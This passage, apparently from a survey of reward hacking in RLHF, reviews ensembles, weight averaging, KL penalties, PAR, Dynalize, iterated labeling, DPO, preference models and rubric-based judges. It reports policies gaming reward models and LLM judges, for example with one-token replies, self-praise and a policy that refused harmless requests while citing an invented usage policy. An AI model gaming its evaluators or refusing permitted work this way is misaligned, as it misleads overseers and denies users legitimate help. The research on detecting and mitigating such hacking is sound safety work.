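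Both kinds of ensemble could still fail under PPO, though the more varied kind failed less often. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After training against the varied ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and the policy copied more of the original text. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because this reduced the chance of errors.

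An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. In the earlier example where length was the only feature, the fitted weight was about 0.85. Suppose five reward models learn weights between 0.80 and 0.90. They then add between 4.0 and 4.5 points to a response five units longer than its rival. Taking the lowest score still adds 4.0 points, and a penalty for disagreement deducts almost nothing because the scores are so close. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are better at showing uncertainty about close comparisons than about responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

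A short calculation shows how much averaging can achieve. Let each model's error be the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance u². The average of k models then has an error variance of

s² + u²/k

If half of each model's error variance is shared with the others, averaging five models removes 40% of a single model's error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the optimized policy converges to the one that is best for the models' average reward, so any bias in that average also biases the policy.

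This helps reconcile the two 2023 studies. Coste and colleagues' gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality, so any bias the proxies learned from it would not have counted as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles and a language model that had not seen those comparisons. The language model detected more reward hacking, which suggests that a judge trained on the same data as the ensembles misses some of the errors they share.

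Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most developers, and even a cheaper ensemble has to score every response several times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers. Policies trained against it with PPO reached about the same gold reward as policies trained against three separate models. But its three reward estimates depend on nearly all the same parameters, so they probably share more errors than estimates from separate models would.

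### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra computation of scoring with several reward models by merging them into one. They train several copies of the same pretrained network on the same preference pairs, with different learning rates and data orders, and then average each weight across the copies. Because the copies share their pretraining, they stay close enough that the merged model is at least as accurate as the copies are on average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce a useless model.

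A simplified two-layer network shows how merging models differs from averaging their scores. Suppose each training run learns a certain feature with probability p. A run that learns the feature has a weight of 1 for it in both layers, and any other run has 0. The feature's effect on the score is the product of the two weights. Averaging the scores of many runs therefore gives the feature an effect of p, while averaging the weights gives p in each layer and so an effect of p². If one run in five learns a quirk, the quirk keeps 20% of its effect in a score average but only 4% in a merged model.

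This should make merged models less sensitive to mislabeled pairs, which different runs memorize in different ways. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, the merged model memorized fewer of the reversed labels than the score average did. But a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full effect. Ramé and colleagues suggest that such features truly determine quality, but the reward models' shared bias toward lists and long summaries shows that they can also be spurious.

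Policies trained with WARM to write summaries won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labeled the training pairs, so the win rate can't be used to detect biases the reward models learned from those labels. When a separate, larger reward model scored the summaries, quality still collapsed with WARM, but later than with a single reward model. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak score.

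### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is part of the standard training objective, but developers must choose its coefficient β. Ramé and colleagues found that a small β let the policy drift far from the reference policy, while a large β risked keeping it from learning enough. The best β was lower with WARM than with a single reward model, because the policy can move further before quality falls when the reward is more reliable.

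The right coefficient also depends on the size of the reward model's scores. The values of 0.01 and 0.2 in Coste and colleagues' experiment show that an ensemble helped there, but they may not suit reward models whose scores differ in size.

The penalty also doesn't correct the reward model's scores. It discourages useful changes along with harmful ones, and Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

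Early stopping can work just as well if developers have a measure of quality other than the reward. They save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on that measure. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with PPO and tested it ten times during one pass over the training prompts. Without any added protection, the final policy had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, while the best checkpoint from the same run reached 70.5%.

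### Limiting the reward for very high scores

Fu and colleagues also developed a method called Preference As Reward (PAR), which makes it less important to stop at the right moment. PAR compares the score of the policy's response, r, with the score of a response from the reference policy, r_ref, and trains the policy on

σ(r − r_ref)

PAR's reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's response beats a reference response. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities, though one reference was enough in the experiments.

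PAR's logistic function keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Raising the score gap from 0 to 2 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore learns quickly at first and later gains little from very high scores. With β = 0.1, raising the gap from 4 to 8 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving that response by about 10¹⁷ when training on the raw score, but by only 1.19 with PAR.

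PAR doesn't change which of two responses earns more reward. A response that exploits the reward model still earns more than a lower-scoring one that doesn't, but the difference is small once both have high scores. Fu and colleagues found that exploitation is a danger mainly at high scores. The reward model's predicted win rates agreed fairly well with those from DeepSeek-V3, the language model they used as judge, until the predicted rate reached about 80%. Above that level, the judged win rate fell suddenly for most methods that changed only the reward.

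The table compares PAR with other methods, all on the same small model. The win rates are against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Method | End of one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| WARM, five models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

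PAR had the best final policy, but its best checkpoint was no better than ordinary PPO's. PAR's best checkpoint scored slightly below its final policy because Fu and colleagues chose the checkpoints with a different set of prompts, so differences of a point or two mean little. ODIN, which aims to remove length bias, ended with answers four times as long as the starting policy's. Fu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves on one small model, so this doesn't show that ODIN always fails.

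When training continued for a second pass, PAR's win rate held up, while those of WARM and the rescaling method fell. Fu and colleagues concede that hacking is "ultimately unavoidable" if training lasts long enough, and present PAR as a way to allow more time for early stopping.

Part of PAR's benefit may be specific to PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Very large rewards make this prediction harder and can destabilize the policy. GRPO replaces the critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO, and PAR helped only slightly with it.

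### Penalties written during training

PAR treats all very high scores with the same suspicion. Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead looks for particular bad habits that a reward model favors and deducts points for them while training continues. It works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses. It also sees their reward scores and which ones scored above the average for their prompt.
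2. It looks for a bad habit among the high-scoring responses and writes a short description, such as asking two or more questions at once. The habit has to appear in responses to at least two prompts, and no existing penalty may already cover it.
3. A smaller language model acts as judge and checks every new response against the list of penalties.
4. Dynalize drops a penalty after a step in which no sampled response triggers it.

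The policy then trains on

reward model's score − 0.5 · number of penalties triggered

Writing penalties happens in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

The policy learns from comparing 16 responses to the same prompt. If one response scores 1 point above the average and is the only one to trigger any penalties, two penalties shrink its lead to about 0.06 points. But if all 16 responses trigger the same penalties, they all lose the same number of points and the comparison doesn't change. A penalty can therefore discourage a habit only while the policy still sometimes responds without it, so it is worth checking for new habits often.

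Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counseling and story writing. For counseling, they used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgments and scored conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6 with the benchmark MindEval. For story writing, they used a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories and scored the policy's stories from 0 to 100 with EQ-Bench Creative Writing. The table's last two columns show averages over the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

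| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at end | Reward model's score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Story writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Story writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores eventually fell. The training method was a variant of GRPO, which has no critic, so removing the critic doesn't reliably prevent hacking. Dynalize ended with lower rewards and better benchmark scores. It also raised the best score on both tasks, which PAR did not.

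The policies trained without penalties developed obvious habits. The share of counseling replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly all stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policies' reasoning, the text they write before answering, which the reward model did not score. In story writing, the share of reasoning texts naming the Reddit forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

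Opening one reply with "Okay" does no harm, but a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that the policy opens most of its replies that way. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained the counseling policy on conversations of up to four replies, with a language model playing the patient. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell, whereas with Dynalize it stayed high.

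Over the 200 steps, Dynalize wrote 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for story writing. Some habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate. Others may have returned in a new form. Four of the counseling penalties, added at steps 25, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations of symptoms or techniques that the patient hadn't asked for. Either the policy kept producing variations, or the check for duplicate penalties missed the overlap.

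### Retraining on the habits already found

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counseling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses in the earlier training run. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored high with the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model.

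The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.61% compared with 78.48%). A policy trained on it still learned to exploit it, and the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The penalties that Dynalize wrote during a run with the new model were mostly different from the earlier ones, so correcting the known habits had left others for the policy to exploit.

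This was only one round of retraining, and Bukharin and colleagues needed two to correct much cruder errors. The method may also have limited what retraining could achieve. The preferred responses needed high scores from the original reward model, so the new pairs probably passed on some of its other biases.

### How far to trust the judge

Dynalize depends on language models to recognize bad habits. GLM 5.2 can easily detect repeated openings or stacked questions, but it might miss a plausible false claim or advice that only a psychologist would know to be wrong. Dynalize also can't act until a habit has appeared in several responses. Checking every response adds to the compute needed for training, and a policy could in principle learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

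Baldo and colleagues measure quality by benchmark scores, which also come from language models. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, so the policy might have learned only to produce text that GLM 5.2 rates highly. To check this, the researchers had two other language models rate the same counseling conversations. At the end of training, Dynalize was ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. Only GLM 5.2 scored the stories.

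About half of the counseling gain comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers using natural-sounding language and avoiding repeated or formulaic phrases. Dynalize raised the final score on this criterion from 2.52 to 3.66, but raised clinical accuracy only from 3.54 to 3.73. The evidence that it removes verbal habits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the counseling more accurate. The results include no human comparison of the trained policies.

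### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

The reward model usually learns from the starting policy's responses, but as the policy trains, the responses to be scored become less and less like those. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a reward model can only give length a fixed weight. Trained on answers of 100 to 200 words, it learns to favor length. Once the policy writes 400-word answers, the weight should be negative, and more comparisons of short answers would not reveal this.

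Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model at intervals without collecting new labels. They give each old pair more weight if the current policy is more likely to produce its two responses. The weight is

[π(y₁ | x) / π_start(y₁ | x)] · [π(y₂ | x) / π_start(y₂ | x)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the responses and π_start is the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to give each response, the pair counts nine times as much. In experiments on summarization and chat, this produced better policies than standard PPO.

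Reweighting can't add information about responses that nobody has compared. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the logarithm of the probability ratio averages 10 over the current policy's responses, which means a ratio of about 22,000. The old dataset is unlikely to contain many such responses, and the few it does contain would dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues mention a standard remedy, raising the weights to a power below 1, but this introduces some bias.

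New labels on the current policy's responses would address the problem more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi used a gold model to label preferences for 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. Fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. The first policy's gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats, but policies trained on only the newest comparisons still had positive gold reward at that distance. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, though some overoptimization remained after four rounds.

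Wolf and colleagues also found that each round should start from the original policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, even with an updated reward model. By then its responses had become less varied, so training had fewer distinct responses to choose between. Starting from the original policy lost the progress of earlier rounds, but the improved reward model more than made up for that loss.

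There is much less evidence from human labels. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers collected new comparisons in rounds while building their 2022 assistant because their reward models lacked data on high-scoring responses. That work doesn't isolate the effect of fresh human labels on reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues' failed retraining doesn't show that effect either, because its pairs came from a language model's penalties and the old reward model's scores.

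Cost and delay are the main obstacles. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons would be a small amount of labeling compared with InstructGPT, for which contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. But people would have to finish labeling each round before the next reward model could be trained, while a penalty written by a language model can take effect within a few training steps.

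## Would another kind of reward signal avoid the problem?

With ensembles, KL penalties and fresh comparisons, a reward model still learns one score per response from the pairwise logistic loss. Researchers have also changed the loss, dropped the separate reward model, given up the single score, and replaced the reward model with a language model that judges in words. Some of these alternatives handle noisy labels better, but response quality still declined in most experiments that optimized hard against them.

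### Classifying responses as winners and losers

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so it doesn't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. They train an ordinary classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log odds of winning serve as the score r, and the loss for one pair is

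loss = −log σ(r_preferred) − log σ(−r_rejected)

Unlike the pairwise logistic loss, this loss changes if both scores rise by the same amount, so it does not leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

If preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, the classifier's optimal score is log(p₊ / p₋), the same result Pukdee and colleagues derived for the Bradley–Terry loss. The methods differ when it matters which responses are compared. For example, if a good response is compared only with excellent ones, it is always rejected and the classifier learns that it is bad, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss takes the other response's score into account.

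Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with responses from six language models and labels from gold reward models. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a numerical summary of each response. In best-of-500 sampling, the classifiers generally selected responses with a higher gold reward than the Bradley–Terry models did. The classifiers also lost less quality as label errors increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. People disagree far more often than that, so the noisy case is more realistic.

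Comparing responses to different prompts also produced substantially better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when they were the best and worst of ten.

These experiments show that classification can make better use of noisy labels, but not that it resists exploitation. Sun and colleagues didn't train policies with reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores matter as well as their order.

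A classifier can learn the same spurious features. Suppose every pair contains a short response and one that is a unit longer, and the longer one wins 70% of the time. A classifier that sees only length gives the longer response log odds of 0.85 and the shorter one −0.85. The score gap is 1.69, twice the gap the Bradley–Terry loss would produce, so a policy trained with the same KL penalty would favor length more strongly.

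Reward models can also be trained to predict ratings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used a dataset with both ratings and preference labels, and found that reward models trained on the ratings did much better than Bradley–Terry models trained on the preference labels. An earlier comparison with models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. The preference data also left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, so the training data differed as well as the loss.

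### Training the policy directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit. It treats the policy itself as one, with the implicit reward

β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and applies the pairwise logistic loss to the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy.

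Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and measured quality by the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. Policies with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the training data.

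Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-N sampling, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall in win rates than for the exact shape of the curve.

The experiment also tested two other losses, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses a squared error that pulls each gap in implicit reward towards a fixed target. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it is wide enough. Quality rose and then fell with all three losses, so DPO's logistic function can't be the only cause of the decline. IPO was less prone to it, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so penalizing gaps that are too wide may help more than ceasing to widen them.

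A small example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how DPO can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. Annotators compare A with B twice, and each wins once. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy makes A and B equally likely. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 minimize the loss, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, with which the policy almost always gives C, a response that nobody has judged.

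A separate reward model would also have to extrapolate to score C. But in reinforcement learning, the policy produces C during training, so developers could notice it and have people compare it with other responses. Standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset and never samples from the policy. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the data under all three losses.

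Theoretical work has found related failures. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one sample of a poor response can make DPO, IPO and similar methods learn a very poor policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy doesn't prevent this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where DPO fails even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In that example, whether the policy improves or gets worse depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

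Several variants of DPO are designed to be more cautious about responses that the training data covers poorly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, much as cautious ensembles combine reward models.

### Models that compare two responses

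A general preference model takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring each one separately. It can therefore represent cycles, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot. The simplest version would run a network on every pair, so ranking 100 responses would take 4,950 predictions.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids this by giving each response a vector. With two dimensions, each response can be a point on a circle, and the log odds that A beats B are

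c · sin(angle of B − angle of A)

If A, B and C lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and c is 0.8, the model reproduces the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

But no point on the circle beats all three, so this model can't represent a fourth response that everyone prefers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions helps only partly, because for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model still can't represent a clear winner. The paper's own model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score can beat every response in a cycle.

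This improved results on RewardBench 2 by 1.23% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The small gain is unsurprising if cycles matter as little as they did in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena.

The added flexibility has a drawback. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) illustrate it in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* with K responses to one prompt, where every pair receives n labels. They assume that each response i has a true reward r_i and that i beats j with probability 1/2 + r_i − r_j, a linear analogue of the Bradley–Terry model.

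An unrestricted preference model estimates each probability from that pair's n labels alone. A reward model can estimate each r_i from all K − 1 comparisons involving response i, because they all depend on the same number. With 95% confidence, the largest error in any estimated probability is at most

- √(log(40M) / (2n)) for the preference model, where M = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs
- √(2(K − 1) · log(40K) / (nK²)) for the reward model.

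With 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, these limits are about 0.25 for the preference model and 0.04 for the reward model. As the number of responses K grows, the ratio between them grows on the order of √K. Upper limits can exaggerate a difference, but the standard errors differ by a similar factor. When two responses are evenly matched and other pairs are close to even, the standard error is 0.05 for the preference model and about 0.007 for the reward model. A policy searching for overrated responses could therefore find much larger errors in the preference model.

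The example favors the reward model by assuming that true rewards exist. It also uses a preference model that learns nothing from one pair about another, while real preference models are networks that share features across pairs. The example therefore shows that a more flexible model can need more labels, but not how many more it needs in practice.

### Searching for comparisons that need labels

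Formenti and colleagues propose using optimization to find a preference model's errors before a policy exploits them. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, then trained two language models with opposing objectives. The first writes a response, and the second reads it and writes an alternative. The second is trained to make the five preference models disagree about which response is better, and the first is trained to keep that disagreement low. People could then label the comparisons that cause the most disagreement.

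Disagreement within the ensemble indicated errors. The ensemble matched the labels of a language model serving as the gold standard 92.0% of the time in the tenth of held-out pairs with the least disagreement, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. Training the two language models also raised the share of comparisons that caused high disagreement and reversed the gold preference from 4.4% to 9.6%.

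These figures count errors per comparison generated, but the money is spent on labels. Of the trained models' high-disagreement comparisons, 29.7% reversed the gold preference, while 34.3% of all comparisons from the untrained models did. Labeling the untrained models' comparisons at random would therefore have revealed slightly more errors per label, although more of them might have been near-ties. Formenti and colleagues didn't retrain the preference models on the comparisons they found, so it is unknown whether retraining would make the models harder to exploit.

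### Tricks that fool LLM judges

An LLM judge can explain its assessment, and it doesn't need a new set of preference pairs for every task. But policies can learn to exploit it too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted answers with no content, even though it had a reference solution to compare them with. A response containing only an opener such as "Solution", or just a colon, could earn a reward.

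*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can predict which trick a policy will exploit first. Its predictor was how often the starting policy used a trick multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times.

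They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a trick, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest expected number of rewards. In only six of those runs was it the trick the judge accepted most often. This helps explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one.

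Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples responses in groups of eight and computes each one's training signal as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A response that earns the group's only reward through a trick gets a signal of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each rewarded response when six of the eight earn rewards.

The starting policy hardly ever used these tricks, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them occasionally. Without this step, the policy exploited nothing within 300 training steps. The results are good evidence about which known trick spreads first, but they don't show how often a policy would discover one without being taught.

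### When the gold judge is fooled too

Letting the judge reason before it scores seems a natural improvement. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a 120-billion-parameter language model as the gold judge to label training data for smaller judges, which then supplied rewards for three policies.

Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually earned high rewards from that judge but low scores from the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Neither a KL penalty nor giving a judge written criteria from the gold judge prevented it, although the criteria raised the judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

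With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising. But the researchers read the responses of one policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it produced a refusal that cited a usage policy against writing essays, included made-up text for that usage policy, and praised the refusal itself. The gold judge still gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against them.

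The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%.

The judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and may have learned its blind spots too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score fell again. In any experiment that relies on a gold model, a rising gold reward can mean that the policy has learned to fool that model too.

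### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

A rubric's separate criteria make errors easier to locate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this to distinguish mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three leading language models then checked which criteria the responses really met.

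With the weaker judge, the reward rose much faster than the three checkers' scores. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge had often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

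A stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After a policy was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, the three checkers preferred its responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same checkers preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses had improved by 1.07 points in completeness but fallen by 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

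The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore gain points by adding material, and its responses became longer and contained more false claims. This explanation rests on correlations, and no humans compared the responses. Still, it suggests why it is useful to add penalties for things a response should not do, as Dynalize does.

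Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much damage individual biases do by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature to a rubric judge's score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and, separately, on health questions. The table gives the policy's scores on one benchmark for each task.

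| Feature earning a bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| None | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| A fixed format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 43.2 |

The policy began to exploit the bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with response quality. In two of the eight settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because the feature was rare in that kind of response. A short training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

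Developers can also change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. It describes another method, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. Dropping criteria can make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for false claims.

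### Rewards checked by programs

The automatic checks that developers use for mathematics and code need no preference labels, and a confident tone doesn't affect their results. But Mahmoud and colleagues point out that many questions in medicine and science have no such check, because a good answer must be correct, complete, relevant and safe at once. Creative writing and advice also lack one. Even where checks exist, they cover only what developers thought to test, so a policy can still learn to mislead people, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.
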